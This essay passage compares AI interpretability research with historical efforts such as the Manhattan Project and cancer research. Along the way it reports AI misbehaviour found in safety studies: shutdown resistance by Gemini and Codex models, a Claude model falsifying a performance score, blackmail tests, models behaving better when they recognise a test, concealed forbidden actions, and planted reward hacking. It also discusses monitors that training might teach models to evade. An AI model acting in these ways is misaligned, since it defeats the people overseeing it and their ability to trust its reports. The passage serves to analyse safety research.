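| Quick, cheap experiments? | Partly: quick measurements, but years to make the metal | Partly: quick engine tests, but costly | No: quick in some animals, impossible in people | Yes: one trial needed 42 patients and about a year |

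Some of these answers are debatable. A virologist in 1964 might have answered "partly" on technique, because researchers could already find cancer viruses in mice and chickens. Even with that answer, the virus programme would still be well behind the other three.

The bomb project had a governing theory but no working technique, and the reverse was true of leukaemia research. Both succeeded, so neither condition is necessary by itself. The virus programme had neither, and it also lacked a reliable way to recognise success. Lacking this third condition is particularly dangerous, because researchers can then spend years following false results, as they did with contaminated cell cultures.

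Simply counting the answers would be a mistake, because a theory that shows a goal is possible may help very little in predicting how long the work will take. Fusion had a governing theory in the 1950s, and by the end of the decade physicists could state how hot and dense the fuel had to be and how long they had to hold it together. Like the bomb's designers, they had no working technique, but the bomb's designers mostly lacked numbers that they could measure with small samples. The fusion researchers could not predict how their hot gas would behave, and each larger machine took years to build. More than seventy years after the American effort began, no fusion plant sells electricity.

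The questions also came partly from the four missions, so those missions cannot prove that the questions work. The two efforts against HIV are a somewhat better test, because both began with the same knowledge of the virus. Judged by the questions, the drugs were more promising than the vaccines, because researchers knew which enzymes to block and could get quick results in patients. The drugs did succeed, while the vaccines failed.

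The questions would have failed for the respiratory syncytial virus vaccine in 1965. Doctors had a method that worked against polio, knew which virus to target, and could count the children who became ill. A strict reading of the second question would have made them more cautious, since nobody had yet shown that the method worked on this virus. But it would not have revealed that vaccinated children could become more seriously ill than unvaccinated ones.

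## What has safety-motivated interpretability promised, and what has it delivered?

Over the past decade, governments and AI companies have set several practical goals for interpretability, some with deadlines. Researchers can now find particular concepts inside commercial AI models and change them, and they have used this to catch problems that ordinary tests missed. But they still cannot explain how a whole model works, and in 2025 and 2026 two leading teams stopped making that their main aim.

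### What researchers do inside a model

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Its developers use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, then train it further to act as an assistant. They do not write the rules it follows, so they know how they trained it but not what method it has learned. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, where the grower chooses the water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

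The network turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that change the numbers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. They can read and alter every activation, but nothing in the network shows what any of them means.

A probe is the simplest way to find out whether a model represents a concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a model with only three neurons, whose activity is recorded as three numbers called activations. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations to get (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a direction. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number and adds the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3)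 score 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or 0.665, while (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15, so the first text is more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples with and without the concept.

Steering uses a direction to change what the model does:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. Anthropic amplified the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

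A researcher using a probe has to know which concept to look for. Work on image models between 2014 and 2020 suggested that people could also find concepts by examining single neurons. Researchers found one neuron that responded to wheels and another that detected cars partly by the wheels underneath. In language models, though, most neurons respond to many unrelated things. This mixing, called superposition, lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If every pair has its own meaning, 100 neurons can represent 4,950 concepts, but no single neuron has a clear meaning.

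A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns to rebuild the activations, x, from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f gives the strength of that feature in the text. The training penalises both errors in x and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one text. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it stands for. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3 per cent of them.

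Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". In March 2025 Anthropic described a tool for tracing such steps in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fortune (2025) compared the tool to the scans neuroscientists use to see which parts of a brain are active. Circuits have also shown that Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line leading to it. According to Amodei, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects there are millions.

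### Four goals

| Goal | Announced | Deadline | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Explainable AI programme: systems whose decisions users can understand | 2016 | 2021 | Ended with a range of methods and user studies, but no general way to explain a large network |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team: solve the main technical problems of aligning AI more capable than people | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
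| Anthropic: interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | 2027 | No public evidence that Anthropic has reached it |
| US AI Action Plan: breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness | July 2025 | None | No date or measure to judge it by |

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, designed its programme for people who had to decide whether to trust a system's recommendation. Most of that work came before today's chatbots. OpenAI's plan was about alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers intend. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team intended to use automated interpretability as one of its checks. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, less than a quarter of the way through the planned period. The effort therefore ended for organisational reasons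 and gives little evidence about whether the science could have met the deadline. The US plan recommended a new research programme led by DARPA.

Of the four aims, Anthropic's is the most specific about what interpretability should do. Gülen (2025) reported it in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In the longer term, Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan for AI models that would very likely find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again.

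In the same essay, Amodei made a more cautious forecast. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he was unwilling to see companies deploy them without understanding them better. The earlier date therefore seems to reflect when people would need the tool more than how long he expected the research to take.

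### The ambitious and the pragmatic programme

Researchers disagree about how much they need to understand about neural networks. Ambitious interpretability aims to work out fully how the networks compute what they do. If it succeeded, developers could look for deception in a model's computation instead of inferring it from what the model writes. Pragmatic interpretability aims to solve chosen safety problems with partial understanding. Its supporters measure progress on proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for a safety goal on future ones.

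In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from the ambitious to the pragmatic programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to start with a safety goal, choose a proxy task for it, and try the simplest methods first. For more exploratory work, they recommend checking after about two weeks whether it is producing anything. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could do well on a test but miss more careful deception.

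The team's investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how simple these methods can be, because it did not require examining the model's activations. The model was solving mathematics problems and had received a warning that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

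An OpenAI researcher defended the other programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the same month. The first argument is that if a model has hidden aims, several explanations may fit its behaviour, and a full account of the mechanism could settle which is right. The second is that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, so a safety technique that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who understand why the technique works have a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

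One reply to the essay questioned whether full understanding is possible even in principle. A large model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question about the model with certainty would also require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Another reply supported the ambitious programme because partial tools have a built-in limit. If developers train a model until a detector stops reporting a problem, they may teach the model to hide the problem from the detector. Both objections seem broadly sound to me, though neither gives a way to tell how soon a partial method would fail or how complete an explanation has to be.

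### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind team changed course partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For the first six months, the researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features. They improved this score but could not tell how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful.

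Neel Nanda's team learned more about autoencoders once it tried them on practical tasks. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe would, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also gave poor results at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders work less well than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are good for finding explanations that researchers had not thought of. For example, autoencoders helped the team discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

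In 2025 the team cut back this work because it no longer thought the technique was useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. Other researchers were also disappointed. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different features, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. These results count against one method but don't prove that nobody can divide a network into meaningful parts.

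### Models that recognise a test

A much cruder technique produced one of the field's clearest practical successes. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran tests that tempt a model to deceive people or cause harm. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

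Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded a model's activations for prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction for test awareness. When the team repeated the tests while steering the model away from that direction, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

That figure comes from an altered model. Steering removed only part of the test awareness, so the rate of bad behaviour in real use could be higher. But steering may also have disturbed other parts of the network and caused some of the bad behaviour seen in the test. Even so, the result gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the original score. A study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's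 models. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less common when they added such remarks.

### Finding a hidden goal

Methods for finding faults in models are hard to score because nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by deliberately giving a model a fault. They trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth could converse with the model but had no access to its activations or training data.

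The exercise is closer to a controlled experiment than most work in the field, because the organisers knew the right answer and the investigators did not. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively. But those teams could also search the training data, so it is unclear how much interpretability contributed to their success. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

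### Smaller circuits

The ambitious programme's best evidence comes from work on simple language tasks. One is indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 a team traced how a small model does this and found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The team did not try to explain the model's other main components, its MLP layers.

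OpenAI's researchers later trained new models in which most connections are zero. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that they could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person could often understand such a circuit fully in a day. To check that they had found the whole mechanism, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the training text, and the model still showed the behaviour.

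This is a large gain in simplicity, but the two results come from different kinds of model. The 2022 team explained a network that already existed, while OpenAI built networks that were easier to explain. The essay's author acknowledges this difference, and also acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The method cannot scale to the most capable models. The author hopes instead to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and to learn from it how to approach the next one.

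### Reading what a model does not write

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers published two methods that turn activations into words. They matter for safety because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influences its behaviour.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. They trained both copies to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible, which is harder if the description leaves out important information.

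They used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder, the method found signs of test recognition in more than 5 per cent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model hardly ever mentioned a test in most of them. Automated investigators with the tool also did better than others at finding planted faults, and could succeed without the training data, which answers part of the doubt about the hidden-goal exercise. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so a fluent description can still be wrong, and the researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

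The second method came in July. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ alters h_final. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from the effect of a particular context. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects, and the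 patterns it finds the J-space.

They tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers by replacing one with another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When they removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

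The lens also found safety problems. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as the model typed the false values. In a blackmail test of Sonnet 4.5, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in the ordinary test, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed those patterns. This agrees with the earlier steering result, which came from a different method.

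The J-space typically holds about 25 active patterns at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activations. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and can label only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word. An empty reading therefore does not rule out a harmful plan. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that discards some of the noisy data, but they present it as preliminary.

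### The 2027 aim at the end of 2026

Interpretability is now a regular part of how Anthropic checks its models. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company wrote that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. In the same update, it retired its published alignment goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals would work better. The roadmap does not mention the 2027 aim.

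In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted away from trying to understand networks fully. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models reason and generalise. One reason is that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI models, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the team now spends much of its time investigating why.

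Whether Anthropic can still reach its aim depends partly on what it meant. "By 2027" may mean before the year begins or before it ends, twelve months later. "Most model problems" is harder to pin down, because researchers have found several serious problems but do not know how many they missed. They can measure how often they detect faults planted for a test, but they have not yet shown that the same rate would hold for natural ones. On this evidence, Anthropic has useful diagnostic tools but is still well short of a reliable check-up.

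### False findings

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found activity in its brain that appeared to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same weakness. The paper also compares the field with psychology and the social sciences, where questionable research practices produced many false positives.

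They demonstrated it with a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights they had set at random, so it had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished praise from criticism. Several patterns in its activations correlated with the reviewers' opinions, and a probe predicted those opinions better than chance.

This can happen in two simple ways. A researcher who checks 200 unrelated patterns at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about ten to pass by chance. A random network also preserves some information about which words it received, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews even if the network doesn't use that association. Other studies have also found readable sparse autoencoder features and plausible circuits in random networks.

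The obvious remedy is to also run every method on a random network, and to believe only results that are clearly stronger in the trained one. Méloux and colleagues found that this removed some false discoveries from probing and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call it a very low bar, because they think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Large networks often contain backup routes, so switching off a component that matters may change nothing, and two different circuits may each seem sufficient to produce a behaviour.

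The swapping experiments of 2026 stand up to this criticism better than most earlier work. A random network would not answer "6" after a researcher swapped a spider for an ant. Gurnee and colleagues also compared their results with controls. When they switched off the attention heads that seemed to spread J-space content, 67 per cent of the top 25 words remained in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off randomly chosen heads. Such tests show that a pattern has an effect, but they do not rule out other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

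### How much theory there is

Interpretability has no governing theory yet. Researchers cannot calculate, for example, how much of a network's activity a tool must explain before they can rule out a hidden plan. The DeepMind team had trouble with its autoencoder scores for this reason.

In a 2025 review of the field's open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement. Researchers have no agreed way to divide a network into its natural parts, and the common assumption that concepts correspond to directions in its activations may not always hold. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. It takes this as a sign that the field can measure progress, since there are weaker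 tests to improve on first. That is reasonable, but a score of zero doesn't show how far away success is. In January 2026 researchers published a collection of models that still needed explaining, each with fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers, whereas commercial models have billions.

Several approaches might supply parts of a theory. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, might explain why trained networks can handle examples they have not seen. Computational mechanics, which studies how systems store information about their past, might explain how networks represent uncertainty. Supporters of each approach still mainly describe its potential.

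Gurnee and colleagues tested some predictions of global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience. It holds that the brain has many specialised systems and a small shared channel that makes selected information available to all of them. One version predicts that ambiguous information should resolve abruptly into one interpretation when it enters the channel. The researchers mixed the activations for two country names in different proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about a third of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry meaning, they jumped to one country or the other.

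The theory also suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with patterns for things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it behaves. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns. The theory therefore made predictions that could have failed, which most ideas in the field have not done. But the researchers point out that language models lack several of the brain features the theory describes. The theory also gives no way to calculate what share of a model's harmful plans would pass through the part researchers can read.

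## Which pattern does interpretability resemble?

Which pattern interpretability resembles depends on the goal. Researchers used the same knowledge of HIV to develop drugs that worked and vaccines that did not, so a field can be ready for one goal but not another. Interpretability researchers have at least three goals. The most modest is to find and correct a chosen problem in a current model, such as a tendency to behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's aim of reliably detecting most model problems is much harder, and explaining everything a model computes is harder still.

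### The five questions

The table applies the five readiness questions to each goal, using what researchers knew at the end of 2026.

| Question | Correct a chosen problem | Detect most problems reliably | Explain a whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing theory? | No | No | No |
| Working technique? | Yes: probes and steering | Partly: current tools find some problems and miss an unknown number | Partly: only for small circuits, mostly in specially trained models |
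| Undisputed measure? | Partly: behaviour changes, but the reason may be unclear | No: nobody knows how many problems a model has | No: no agreed definition of full understanding |
| Still target? | Partly: a trained model stays the same, but a new one soon replaces it | No: the tool must work on future models, which may learn to evade it | Partly: as for a chosen problem |
| Quick, cheap experiments? | Yes | Partly: only with planted faults | Partly: quick in small models, slow in large ones |

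Researchers can follow every multiplication and addition in a neural network, but they lack a theory that connects interpretability's measurements to its goals. Similarly, physicists had an excellent theory of atoms in 1971, but it could not explain how a cell becomes malignant. In interpretability, for example, sparse autoencoders always leave part of a model's activations unexplained. Smith and colleagues report that larger autoencoders find new concepts in the part that smaller ones missed, but nobody can calculate how many more remain or whether any of them matter for safety.

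Techniques are further along than theory. Steering has changed how a commercial model behaves in safety tests, so it counts as a working technique for that problem. Techniques for explaining a whole model partly work at best. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe an attempt on a larger model. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, that handle a single task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but it performed worse when they slightly changed the task's format.

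Measurement is the weakest point. Planted faults give researchers a known answer to check against, but even the hidden-goal exercise was easier than the real task. Smith and colleagues note that a small fraction of the training documents given to investigators were obviously suspicious, so some teams could succeed with a clever text search. Researchers have no known answers for faults that arise naturally. Cancer researchers had a more reliable measure, because they could count deaths even when they could not explain them.

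New models arrive every few months, and a finding about one may not hold for the next. But newer models can also let researchers study behavior that was rare in earlier ones. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently in tests, but according to Smith and colleagues, they saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Nanda says the work on test awareness became possible only with more capable models.

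Interpretability's strongest point is the experiments it allows. In the Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle*, Thomas Fel calls a model a "glass box", since people can see every number inside it but don't yet know what the numbers mean. Researchers can copy the model, change one number and run it again, which no doctor can do with a patient. But complete access doesn't guarantee an answer. Biologists had HIV's full genetic sequence by 1985 and still have no vaccine.

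Rival companies and most other outsiders do not have this access to the leading models. DeepMind's team explained why Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down, and clearer instructions solved the problem in Gemini. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with those instructions. The DeepMind team could not find out why, because OpenAI does not release those models' weights, the numbers set during training.

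By these scores, correcting a chosen problem looks much like treating childhood leukaemia around 1962. Researchers have no theory of the cause, but they have a working technique that they can improve quickly. Detecting most problems is closer to the virus programme of 1964, whose managers had no agreed way to recognise success.

### Sparse autoencoders and the virus programme

The work on sparse autoencoders and the virus programme share more than a lack of theory. Virologists invested heavily in the idea that viruses cause human cancer, and interpretability researchers in the idea that a network's activations break down into readable concepts. Both ideas were plausible but unconfirmed. The virologists' pictures of particles and the DeepMind team's error scores for its autoencoders also revealed little about what each group was trying to achieve.

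Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has doubted interpretability for years, commented on the post by Smith and colleagues, blaming a "genius worship culture" for keeping the approach dominant for so long. Many readers disagreed. Even if he is right, admired researchers can only persuade others to follow them, whereas three officials controlled most of the virus programme's money.

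Interpretability researchers also changed course much sooner. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and announced in March 2025 that it was cutting back on that work, whereas the virus programme ran for almost ten years before an outside committee reviewed it. The DeepMind team could judge its method quickly because it had simpler alternatives, probes and steering, to try on the same tasks. Virologists had no simpler method that was already finding human cancer viruses.

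The idea behind autoencoders may prove half right, as the virus hypothesis did. Smith and colleagues suspect that networks have some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest. How much this matters for safety depends on where dangerous behaviour comes from. A deliberate plan to deceive people might show up in the clear structure, but an odd reaction to a rare situation might not.

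### Wentworth's argument about cancer funding

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used the War on Cancer to argue against large public funding for his own field. When someone asked him how $100 billion a year could possibly slow alignment research down, he replied with a chart showing that cancer drugs pass clinical trials less often than other drugs. He thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in cancer funding would merely bring the pass rate back to normal, with roughly the same benefit to patients.

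The chart does not support such a large cut. Suppose 4 per cent of cancer drugs succeed and 12 per cent of other drugs do. If companies test 1,000 cancer drugs, patients get 40 new treatments. If companies test only 100 and the success rate rises to 12 per cent, patients get 12. Those 100 drugs would yield 40 treatments only if the success rate rose tenfold, to 40 per cent. Trials are also a poor measure of government research, because drug companies pay for many of them, while much of the NCI's money went to basic biology. Wentworth acknowledged that research projects and trials do not correspond one to one.

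Wentworth also argues, independently of the chart, that a field's typical researchers, rather than its best, decide which work becomes influential. If a lot of new money attracts many people who do useless work, they will defend standards that make this work look good, and funders who rely on expert opinion will adopt the same standards. Cancer research kept advancing because clinical trials eventually showed what worked. Alignment has no such test, so Wentworth expects an influx of money to do more damage there, and he would prefer no funding to public funding.

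The virus programme partly supports this worry, since contractors judged one another's work and the budget grew while the targets became vaguer. But experienced virologists ran it, so private funders who know the field well could make the same mistake. This weakens Wentworth's case against public money in particular.

Other commenters disputed whether alignment resembles cancer research. One thought that secure public-sector jobs help a field, and cited France, which by his count had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States. Another answered that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. A third expected interpretability to suffer less than theoretical work because its experiments give decent feedback. Wentworth agreed that such experiments can be a useful foundation,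 but warned that a field that pursues only questions with good feedback will ignore the most dangerous ones.

### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

Some people think interpretability is mainly a matter of effort and time. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial reason for optimism, expresses confidence in *on optimism for interpretability* that people can build the necessary tools. The essay says the open question is whether they can do so before companies widely deploy AI far more capable than humans. Sidney Farber was similarly confident about cancer in 1969.

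Comparison with the Manhattan Project is a stricter test of such confidence. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022), Chris van Merwijk imagined a crash programme with dozens of leading scientists and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He doubted that it could succeed within a few years if it started from the knowledge of the time, because researchers had no adequate roadmap and did not agree on what the problem was.

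In the comments on his post, Yitz asked whether an atomic physicist would have predicted the Manhattan Project's success just before it began. sanxiyn replied that the theory of the bomb had been considerably more advanced than the theory of aligned AI. Physicists had two main unknowns, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which a plant could separate it. Dividing the mass by the rate gave the time they needed. In this account, plutonium and implosion were gambles to get a bomb sooner.

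Van Merwijk agreed about the difference in theory. Sanxiyn overstated the physicists' knowledge by saying that the early estimates of critical mass were within a factor of ten of each other. The real range was wider, but the physicists knew what to measure. Nobody in interpretability can name two quantities from which to calculate how long a reliable detector will take to develop.

The philosophers Friederich and Dung object to the comparison itself. Writing in the journal *Mind & Language*, they argue that talk of "solving" alignment often rests on five questionable assumptions:

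- alignment is all or nothing;
- it is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in the world and not just in how people sort things;
- it is mainly a technical and scientific problem;
- people can realistically achieve it;
- they can turn it into something clear enough to test.

Friederich and Dung fear that this way of thinking encourages people to develop and deploy AI irresponsibly fast. Their criticism is less relevant to a narrow task, such as finding out whether a model recognises a test. It applies well to "most model problems", because people can disagree about what counts as a problem and how serious it is.

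In 2026, Roger Dearnaley tried to measure how hard alignment is, using a scale from the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP in between. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer it can quickly check. With the help of AI models, Dearnaley estimated how much work people had put into each of the three.

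| Effort | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, from the rocket equation to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, 2001 to 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley guesses that alignment research is 10 to 20 per cent complete. If it has taken about 10,000 person-years so far, the middle of his range for effort to date, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. That is more than steam engine safety took, but only about 1 to 3 per cent of the effort that went into Apollo.

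The guess about how much of the work is complete is the least certain number here, because nobody has a theory that shows how much remains. Dearnaley also starts the count for rocketry with the rocket equation, so nearly all of that work came after engineers had a governing theory, whereas alignment researchers have done their first 10,000 person-years without one. He thinks that if alignment needs an idea that hardly anyone is working on, P versus NP is the better comparison, and money and people alone would not solve alignment.

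The history of steam engines is a reason not to assume the worst, because engineers were improving safety valves and inspecting boilers while physicists were still developing thermodynamics.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* draws a different warning from Apollo. Landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so the scientists' work also served the arms race. The essay suggests that interpretability similarly helps companies build more capable AI by showing them where their models are inefficient.

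There is some evidence for this, although it comes from a defender of the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers the complaint that interpretability has produced no major innovations. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern. This discovery led to better designs for another kind of network. If such discoveries speed up AI development, interpretability researchers will have less time to finish their work, whereas cancer researchers never had to worry that a discovery would make the disease advance faster.

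### Childhood leukaemia

Pragmatic interpretability most resembles the treatment of childhood leukaemia, where partial understanding was also enough to make progress. Anthropic's researchers derived the direction they used against test awareness from a single pair of prompts, and they had a very incomplete understanding of what the model was doing. Smith and colleagues, who describe the work, cannot think of another method they would expect to do better.

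Leukaemia treatment also shows why one partial method may not be enough. Just as resistant cells survived a single drug, the faults a single detector misses may survive training against that detector. If two detectors each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But two probes that read the same activations could easily fail together, so a probe would be more useful alongside a different kind of evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its behaviour over many tests.

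The comparison with leukaemia is too optimistic in two ways. A model may behave better because someone is examining it, and leukaemia cells do not. The drugs that worked on leukaemia did much less for most solid tumours, and interpretability methods that work on current models may similarly fail on far more capable ones.

Smith and colleagues accept that some problems are not ready even for trial and error. For example, they think it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but they find this hard to study productively now because they are unsure what those models will look like. In such cases, they usually advise researchers to wait.

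### Curiosity or a practical goal

In 1970 Farber wanted to use what doctors already had, while Robert Marston wanted more basic knowledge first. Interpretability researchers now have a similar dispute. Smith and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value results within two to five, because very capable AI might arrive that soon. They think the field does too much curiosity-driven basic research because many researchers enjoy it most.

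They do not want undirected work to stop. They agree that it might produce the most important discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. But they claim that one more researcher would do more good on practical problems. Their evidence for this is thin, because they rely on their impression of what colleagues prefer and admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded.

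Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that people can almost never say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how his theory would change the world before inventing it, and considering only plans that might work within ten years. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest, practical work. He thought such work could greatly reduce AI risk without a deep theory of intelligence.

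Ngo wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a solution would work. But Shah thought practical methods could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone being sure beforehand that they would.
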